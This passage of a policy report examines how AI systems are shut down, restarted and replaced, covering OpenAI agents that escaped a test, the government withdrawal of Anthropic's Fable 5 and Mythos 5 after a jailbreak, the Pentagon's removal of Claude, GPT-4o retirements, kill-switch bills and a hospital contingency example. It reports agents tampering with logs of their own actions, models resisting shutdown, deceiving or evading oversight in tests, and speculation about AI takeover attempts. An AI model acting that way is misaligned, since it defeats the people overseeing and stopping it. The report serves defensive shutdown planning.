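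Someone who was not part of the response should check the result. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. It was unusually open in giving the research groups about 1,300 agent transcripts, but it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That left out the signs in May, the decision on 27 June, the repair on 5 and 6 July and most of the agents' later activity inside OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the right to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Public authorities can also demand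 answers. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

A full outside inquiry takes too long to carry out before every restart. These reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI had made the link. A smaller check could take a day. Someone who did not work on the repair would read the case for restarting and look for anything it leaves unexplained. In early July, that person might have asked the team that had seen the message board in May.

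The restart should be gradual, and somebody who can stop it should be watching. The closer the monitoring, the stronger the evidence each quiet day gives that no intruder remains. In the earlier example, if better monitoring raised the daily chance of spotting a remaining intruder from one in ten to one in two, a quiet week would reduce the chance that one was still there to less than 1 per cent. The people watching also need records that the system cannot alter. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so a log showing nothing wrong would have been weak evidence.

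The organisation should write down in advance who can approve a restart and what would make them stop again. OpenAI says it is now setting out who has these powers, and it approves each kind of work separately instead of switching everything back on at once. Waiting delays safety work, because the tests help OpenAI decide what safeguards its models need. But no patient or customer relied on ExploitGym day to day, so OpenAI could have left it off for another week with little harm to anyone outside the company.

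## Switching off an AI that people depend on

A model that people use every day is harder to withdraw than a test like ExploitGym, though the difficulty is rarely technical. Most AI models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so the developer can stop one within hours by refusing requests to it. Whether the model stays off depends largely on the people who relied on it and what else they can use.

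### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend software. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, in an order that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Shortly after midnight, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

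The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card may show which country a customer lives in, but not their citizenship. One company account can also serve thousands of employees, and some customers build the model into products for their own customers. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting everybody off. Ireland's health service and Colonial Pipeline had also stopped everything because they couldn't quickly separate the part that had to stop from the rest.

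On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. A selective restart was probably easier for Mythos 5 because Anthropic already had a short list of its users. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Customers had a good fallback, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The most capable of these was Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few customers can have rebuilt their work around it. Suppose a software team can manage for two days with no AI at all before it misses a deadline. If Opus 4.8 does 90 per cent of what Fable 5 did, then by the earlier formula for tolerable outage the team can manage for 20 days, just longer than the withdrawal lasted. If Opus 4.8 does only 80 per cent, the team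 can manage for ten days.

There is little evidence of how much trouble the withdrawal caused. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not quantify it in either of its statements. The order was meant to improve security, but organisations using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their software lost that tool for at least two weeks. The withdrawal shows that a developer can switch off a leading model in an evening. It is weak evidence about switching off a model that customers have used for a year, or all of a developer's models together.

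### The dispute over the order

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic later learned that the government had acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

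Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. The company then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so an order to Anthropic could not restrict its use.

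These tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger, but weaker evidence about the danger of jailbreaks nobody had yet found. Anthropic itself expects someone eventually to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A government that feared this might reasonably have wanted a pause. But the letter contained no details, so the company did not know at first what it had to fix before it could restart.

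Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model customers got back was slightly less useful. Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

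Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Such suspicion could delay a shutdown in a real emergency, because a company that doubts the government's motives may spend hours with its lawyers before it acts. In June Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

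### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The earlier quarrel had led to a much slower withdrawal. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude on defence work. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was unlawful, though it left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s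 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. There it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also ran inside Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Palantir had built some of Maven's workflows with Claude's programming tool, so to remove Claude it had to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

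Pentagon leaders worried about losing Claude before they decided to remove it. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in a January raid in Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to its access to Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next operation. He raised this with Hegseth, and the leadership realised that it depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

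Anthropic could not have switched Claude off remotely. The district court found it undisputed that the company had no access to the model once the government had installed it in a national security system. Anthropic also couldn't see directly how the military used Claude, and its limits on that use existed only in the contract. But the model might still refuse some requests because of its training, and the Pentagon needed Anthropic for newer versions. Michael later said that depending on one model had been a mistake even without the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The Post Office was locked in to its supplier in the same way, but it took two decades to notice the problem, while the Pentagon took about two years.

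### Why the users resisted

Many of the people who had to give up Claude didn't want to. In an article carried by Air Force Times, Reuters reported that some Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor said the Pentagon's technicians hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff delayed the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows.

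Others delayed because they expected the order to be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting on a settlement before the six months ended. Mixed signals from the government made that bet more attractive. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that, as late as September, the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic.

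A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model in place of Claude was simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time needed at minutes. But each replacement needed security approval, and engineers had to disconnect each tool built around Claude separately. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, staff did some of Claude's work by hand in Excel.

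The users also had to learn the faults of a different model. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Bainbridge had a similar concern about operators who no longer know their plant. A model that is better on average could still be more dangerous for the first few weeks, until its users learn when to distrust it.

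### What the Pentagon had removed

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude slipped twice, according to internal memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The six months Hegseth allowed would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. Contractors also had trouble finding where they were using Claude, because one company's software often contains another's, and a user may not be able to tell which AI model the software uses.

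On 10 September, two weeks after the original six-month deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* cites another interview in which he said that more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's software had been "deleted". Michael did not explain what these percentages counted, and deleting a program doesn't mean that another model has taken over its work.

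The first 90 per cent had taken 195 days. At the same average pace, the rest would have taken about three more weeks, close to the final deadline. But people tend to leave the hardest systems until last. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the March memo let units ask to keep Claude for critical work that had no viable alternative, so some of these systems could stay.

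Maven's move took much less time than Saunders had estimated. His estimate was for replacing one whole system with another, while Maven stayed in place and changed its model. Some units also had little to undo. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps announced within three weeks of the ban that it would not use Claude in Maven. The Pentagon also began arranging replacements immediately, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting.

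Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either, though he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

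Whether the Pentagon's withdrawal was a failed takeback depends on its purpose. The March memo described Anthropic's AI as an unacceptable risk, yet gave commanders 180 days to remove it, and the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran. If the danger was real, the Pentagon tolerated it for more than six months, which is a failed takeback by this report's definitions. Otherwise, this was a change of supplier, and a fast one by government standards. The April memo no longer mentioned an unacceptable risk, which makes the second reading easier to believe.

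### GPT-4o's two retirements

On a Thursday in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and chose, without any outside order, to remove the older GPT-4o and several other models from the menu of its chatbot, ChatGPT. It gave users no warning. By Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from users who had lost a tool they relied on for work, and from others who had lost something closer to a companion. One user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

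When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it judged the new model by what it could do, and GPT-5 was better at many tasks. But many of the people who complained cared about how GPT-4o talked to them. A company can therefore have a capable fallback that its users won't accept.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that users had said they liked GPT-4o's warmth and needed time to move creative work to another model. It had since released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

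That percentage understates the remaining dependence. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them is 700,000 people. Most users could no longer choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid. If one user in 20 paid, which is a guess, about 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o still did. These users were also the most likely to miss it, since they had kept returning to it for six months while newer models were available.

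The second retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI left GPT-4o available for the time being through its API, which other companies use to build models into their own products. This spared those companies a sudden change, but the model was still running. A developer that had to stop a dangerous model would need to end all such access.

### Stopping a model and keeping it off

The two GPT-4o withdrawals appear separately in this comparison because they went so differently.

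| Withdrawal | Who ordered it | How fast the model stopped | What replaced it | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | The same evening | Older Claude models | For 19 days, until the government lifted the order |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the defence secretary | About 90 per cent gone after 195 days | ChatGPT, Grok and some manual work | Yes, but with later deadlines and possible exemptions |
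| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | At once | GPT-5 | No, OpenAI promised to reverse it within three days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | After 15 days' notice | GPT-5.2 | Yes in ChatGPT, though the API stayed open |

OpenAI was as technically able to switch off GPT-4o in August as it was in February. By February, however, most users had already chosen its replacement, and far fewer people were left to object. A law requiring developers to build a stop command would give them only the power that OpenAI already had in August.

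A shutdown is also harder to reverse under pressure when the power to restart a model is separate from the power to stop it. OpenAI could calm its angry users by turning GPT-4o back on, and it did so within days. Anthropic wanted to restore Fable 5 from the first evening, but it needed the government's permission. But this separation also makes a mistaken shutdown last longer. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, its customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days for very little benefit.

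Platformer recommends that developers give users at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before it shut off three of its Claude 3 models in 2025. Some 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco, but Anthropic did not back down as OpenAI had. Notice seems to help, but the comparison is weak evidence because Claude 3 had a much smaller following than GPT-4o.

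An emergency shutdown can't use that method. A developer that discovers a serious danger has to stop the model as abruptly as OpenAI did in August, without spending six months improving the replacement and waiting for people to switch. Users feel the loss immediately but may never see the harm that the shutdown prevented. Some will say the danger was exaggerated, and sometimes they will be right. So a replacement that people are willing to use has to exist before anyone finds the danger.

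The replacement must also not share the original's fault. Opus 4.8 was a sensible fallback for Fable 5 because the government was concerned about the newest model's hacking abilities. If the fault had come from training that several Claude models shared, Anthropic might have had to withdraw them all, as OpenAI did with a whole family of models after the attack on Hugging Face. Customers who had planned to fall back on another Claude model would then have had no replacement. The Pentagon's new policy of using several suppliers protects better against this, but it requires certifying and maintaining several models.

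### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can stop a hosted model because it controls the computers it runs on, or has a contract with whoever does. It can't do this with a downloadable model, because anyone can copy the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, ask other websites to do the same and stop issuing updates, but existing copies will keep working because they don't need to contact the developer. Girnus pointed out in June that earlier attempts to restrict the export of software, such as encryption programs in the 1990s, had generally failed.

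Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks was an intermediate case. Anthropic could not reach it, but the Pentagon could order its own staff and contractors to remove it. Even with that authority and a reporting form for contractors, the search for it took months. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a public model, or the authority to make all of them delete it.

This permanence is an advantage for an organisation worried about losing its supplier. No company or government could have cut off the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack. A hospital might keep such a model as a fallback for the same reason. But if a model later proved dangerous, persuading most users to delete it would not be enough. If 10,000 people had downloaded it and 99 per cent deleted their copies, 100 people would still have the model and could make more copies.

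## What a shutdown plan for AI needs

Nobody can plan to recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, but planning is more useful when a developer hosts the model or an organisation runs it on its own computers. In 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed legal powers to shut AI systems down, and researchers have published broader frameworks for AI emergencies. Nearly all of this work concerns developers, data centres and governments. Organisations that use a model also need to make their own preparations, which developers cannot make for them.

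### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a kill switch in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites that attack and the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government had to use an export law.

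The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

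- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing any output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The department must also consider requiring gentler measures, matched to how serious and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, switch off one of its abilities, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it could consider all this without requiring any backups. The duty would also fall on the AI company, which can offer a hospital an earlier model but not trained staff.

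If the department finds that a "covered incident" has happened, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as it can how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance itself, for example by inspection. The requirements to preserve records and check compliance are sensible, since repairs often destroy evidence and companies sometimes overlook a running copy.

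The bill doesn't require companies to test their stop commands, though the department's rules might. A company that finds a technical defect and corrects it within 30 days has not broken the law. This gives companies a reason to look for defects, but a stop command could be broken for a month without penalty. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must do before it restarts a system.

Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would earn about $137 million a day, so it could pay the penalty and keep the model running, at least for a while.

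Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it this session. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, so from January he will help set the agenda of a House his party controls.

### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill would probably not have covered either of the incidents that its sponsors cite. Its definition of a covered incident includes a system's interference with a shutdown instruction, its concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. But all of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking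 or provoking a system to find its faults.)

OpenAI's July incident began in a structured test. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A lawyer could argue that the test legally ended once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and another company's servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome would be uncertain.

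Some exclusion makes sense. Testers provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown so that developers can correct the behaviour, and a company might test less if every successful test risked a government order. Congress could keep this protection and still cover cases like July's by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

The June order fits the bill's definition less well. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model did not resist a shutdown, cause deaths or pursue a goal of its own. A government worried about what people might do with a model would probably still have to use export law.

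The bill requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If it had applied in July, and OpenAI's 15 days had started when it opened its security incident on the 5th, the report would have been due on the 20th, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes shorter deadlines elsewhere. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

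China's government lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan. Its guidelines for generative AI services set out four levels of severity and four stages of response, from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped. They mainly recommend preventive measures, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and to decide in advance how to respond to any they find.

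### Britain's data-centre amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down whole data centres as well as the AI systems in them. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers use the power only as a last resort. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

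The amendment is stronger than the American bill in three ways. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises to show that they could receive a shutdown order safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. They would also need secure communication channels, so that an order could reach them in an emergency and staff could trust that it was genuine.

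Shutting down a data centre could disrupt much more than shutting down a model, because the same building may also run a bank's payments and a hospital's records. If the model runs in several countries, closing one British site might not stop it. Ministers would therefore need a current list of what each data centre runs, which the amendment does not specifically require.

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government opposed them, which made the proposal unlikely to become law, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

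The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

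### Automatic breakers and planned escalation

A legal power to stop a system is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a review from the American policy institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' published safety policies differed on how to escalate a problem. The review recommends written escalation procedures, regular exercises to test them, and protected channels for employees who want to raise concerns. It warns that a model may behave differently in use from how it behaves in tests, so an emergency plan is needed even if the model passes its tests.

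Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommend that an organisation ask where it will use a system, what the system could affect from there, and which actions it has permission to take. They say the organisation should then remove every permission that the task doesn't need. This makes a later shutdown easier. If a model can only suggest which clinic should see a patient, staff can stop it by ignoring its suggestions. If it can also book appointments, send letters and change records, staff also have to find and correct what it has done.

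Stix and colleagues also argue that AI systems would still have ordinary malfunctions even if researchers completely solved the problem of unwanted goals. They therefore want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, whatever progress researchers make on the models.

Gruetzemacher offers the most detailed guidance on how to respond. For accidental incidents, such as AI systems that drive each other into a spiral, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply. For adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it, he recommends planned escalation. Responders first monitor the system more closely and isolate it. If that fails, they take wider measures, each approved at a higher level, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the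 threat is gone.

The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or large amounts of computing, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could itself be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the incident has done about as much damage as those measures would cause. Taken literally, this would often mean acting too late, because losses can grow very quickly. It would be better to compare the harm a measure would do with the harm it would still prevent.

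Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. In July OpenAI initially treated its agents' behaviour as a security problem and restarted the tests after a day. It is safer to let an automatic breaker stop the system in either case, and allow a quick reset only after someone has ruled out an adversarial cause. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis.

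One proposal is that the breakers used to disconnect an AI system should fail safe, so that the system is also disconnected if the breaker itself breaks. This is right for a system whose loss would do little harm. But Facebook's DNS servers disconnected themselves under a similar rule, which made its 2021 outage worse. A hospital should adopt such a rule only if it can manage without the AI system.

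### What the plan should contain

The table applies the lessons of earlier failures to AI. "User" means the organisation that relies on the model, such as a hospital or a bank.

| Capacity | Failure that shows the need | Who must hold it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach someone who understands them | Knight Capital's unread emails | Developer and user | Introduce a harmless fault without warning and time the response |
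| Authority to stop at once | Knight Capital's engineers, who had no guidance on disconnecting the router | Developer and user, on every shift | Ask whoever is on duty at night to stop a test system without phoning a manager |
| A stop command that works in abnormal conditions | Mizuho's failed cancellations | Developer for the model, user for its own connection to it | Stop a copy under heavy load, halfway through a task |
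| A list of every copy and connection | The version OpenAI overlooked, and the Pentagon's search for Claude | Developer and user | Have an outsider look for uses of the model that are not on the list |
| Out-of-band access | Facebook and Rogers | Developer and user | Turn off the normal network and login system, then ask staff to get in |
| Enough people who can do the work | Canada's pay advisers | User | Do a day's work without the AI and count what gets done |
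| An approved replacement without the same fault | The Pentagon's dependence on Claude, and the Post Office's on Fujitsu | User | Send the replacement a small share of real work every month |
| Clean earlier versions and offline records | Ireland's health service and Maersk | Developer for models, user for its own data | Ask people from outside the team to rebuild one service on empty machines |
| Conditions for restarting | OpenAI's first repair | Developer for the model, user for its own service | Give a reviewer a practice case with an unexplained event in it and see whether they object |

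The user is at least partly responsible for everything in the table, and solely responsible for the people and the replacement. The American bill would not require a hospital to have either, so a developer could comply fully with the bill and still switch off a model that thousands of unprepared organisations relied on.

An organisation that uses a hosted model can usually stop it by cutting its own connection, without asking the developer. This won't stop work the model has already started, such as letters waiting in a mail queue, so the shutdown test has to check for that too. If the model is inside another company's product, the organisation may have to switch off the whole product. It should find out whether this is the case before signing the contract.

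A shutdown plan has to specify who can stop the system at once, and under what conditions. It could let anyone on duty pause the system for an hour, for any honest reason, and require a second person's agreement to keep it off for longer. It should set a time limit for cases that nobody understands, like OpenAI's new rule of pausing after half an hour unless staff can show that the alert is false. It should also promise that nobody will be punished for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, employees who have seen a colleague punished for a mistaken pause will hesitate to stop the system.

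Restarting an AI system should be harder than stopping it. Before a restart, responders should reproduce the failure in an isolated copy, show that the repair prevents it, and check for harm elsewhere. Somebody who did not work on the repair should also read their case for restarting. The plan should name the person who approves the restart, and that person should not be responsible for meeting a deadline that depends on the system.

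An organisation that uses a model also needs its own conditions for restarting it, because a developer that has repaired its model has not checked what the model did to a particular hospital's records. The hospital could keep 500 old cases for which doctors have agreed on the right answer, and test the repaired model on them before using it for new patients. It could then give the model back a tenth of its work on the first day, while staff check the results.

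Finally, people must be able to read the plan during the emergency, so they need a printed copy with phone numbers. If the AI system can edit the organisation's documents, the original must be kept where the system can't reach it.

### A hospital group's ten days

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to process 4,000 referrals a day. The AI reads each referral letter from a family doctor, chooses a clinic and decides how soon the patient should be seen. The group once employed 100 people to do this and has kept 15, each of whom can process 40 referrals a day. Managers have decided that a backlog of more than 10,000 would put patients at unacceptable risk.

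The developer withdraws the model because of a serious fault. The 15 staff can process 600 referrals a day, so the backlog grows by 3,400 a day and passes 10,000 in just under three days. Another model could do the work, but security and clinical approval takes ten days, by which time 34,000 patients are waiting.

To keep the backlog within 10,000 for ten days, the group can let it grow by no more than 1,000 a day. It would need 75 staff to process the other 3,000 referrals each day. The last column applies if the replacement handles all new referrals from the tenth day while the staff work through the backlog.

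| Trained staff | Backlog growth per day | Days until backlog reaches 10,000 | Backlog after ten days | Further days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,400 | 2.9 | 34,000 | 57 |
| 45 | 2,200 | 4.5 | 22,000 | 12 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | Never | 0 | – |

With 15 staff, some patients are still affected two months after the shutdown, even though the replacement has worked perfectly for most of that time.

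The group could train 60 people who normally do other jobs and have each of them process referrals for one day a month, instead of employing 60 more people just to wait for an emergency. That takes about as much time as three full-time jobs. But their normal work would have to stop during an emergency, so they can't all come from the same department.

Approving a replacement in advance may be cheaper. The group could test a second model on old referrals, get the approvals and keep the model connected. If switching takes one day, the backlog reaches 3,400, and the existing 15 staff clear it in about six days. The second model should come from a different developer, in case the fault affects a whole family of models. The group has to repeat the approval whenever either model changes significantly.

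The American bill's gentler measures would also help with some faults. If the developer could safely run the model at half speed, the backlog would take about seven days to reach 10,000 instead of three. Slowing the model suits a fault that overloads other systems. It is a poor response to a fault that sends cancer patients to the wrong clinic, because the model would still misdirect half as many patients each day.

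So far the example assumes that the model did no harm before the shutdown. Suppose instead that it had been misjudging referrals for five days before anyone noticed. Staff would have 20,000 old referrals to check. If checking one takes as long as processing it, that is 500 days of work for one person, or nearly a week for all 75 staff, during which nobody would process new referrals. Noticing the fault after one day would cut this work by four-fifths.

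No realistic number of staff can cover everything, so the plan also needs an order of priority. If a tenth of the 4,000 daily referrals are urgent, 15 people can process all 400 urgent ones each day and have time for 200 others. This works only if family doctors mark urgent letters themselves. If the AI normally finds the urgent ones, the staff would have to read all 4,000 letters first.

### When the system resists

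Most of the systems in earlier cases, such as Canada's pay system, did nothing to prevent people from stopping them. Knight's router kept sending orders because nobody had disconnected it. An AI system that resists shutdown is more like the human intruders at the State Department, who made new connections whenever defenders cut the old ones.

In controlled tests, researchers have seen some AI models resist shutdown, deceive people or try to get around oversight. A shutdown plan should allow for this without assuming that every fault is deliberate. Operators should keep logs where the model can't alter them, and confirm any instruction to cancel a shutdown by a second route, such as a phone call to a known number. In some drills, a skilled person should play the model and try to keep it running, because a stop command that works on a passive system could fail against one that resists.

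The comparison with intruders has limits too. A developer can copy a model and run it again in a laboratory, which defenders can't do with a human intruder. The developer can then study the model's written reasoning, repeat the situation that caused the trouble and test whether a repair works. A large model also needs a lot of computing power, usually at sites that their owners can disconnect. But an AI system can run as hundreds of copies at once, as OpenAI's agents did, and unlike most intruders, it may have millions of users who want it back.

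Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less certain of success. This assumes the system would weigh its chances as he expects, and he presents no evidence that one would. But he also says that a system may take bigger risks if it knows its developers will soon replace it, because it has less to lose by acting. Giving users several months' notice of a model's retirement helps them, but if this worry is justified, the developer should watch the old model more closely during those months.

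Past cases are least useful for the most extreme scenarios, because even Ireland's health service and Maersk had outside helpers with working computers. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and a response plan can help only with the first. For the second, he recommends removing the conditions that would make recovery impossible, for example by making sure people can still shut down power stations with physical controls that no software can override.

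### Abuse, false alarms and shutdowns that achieve nothing

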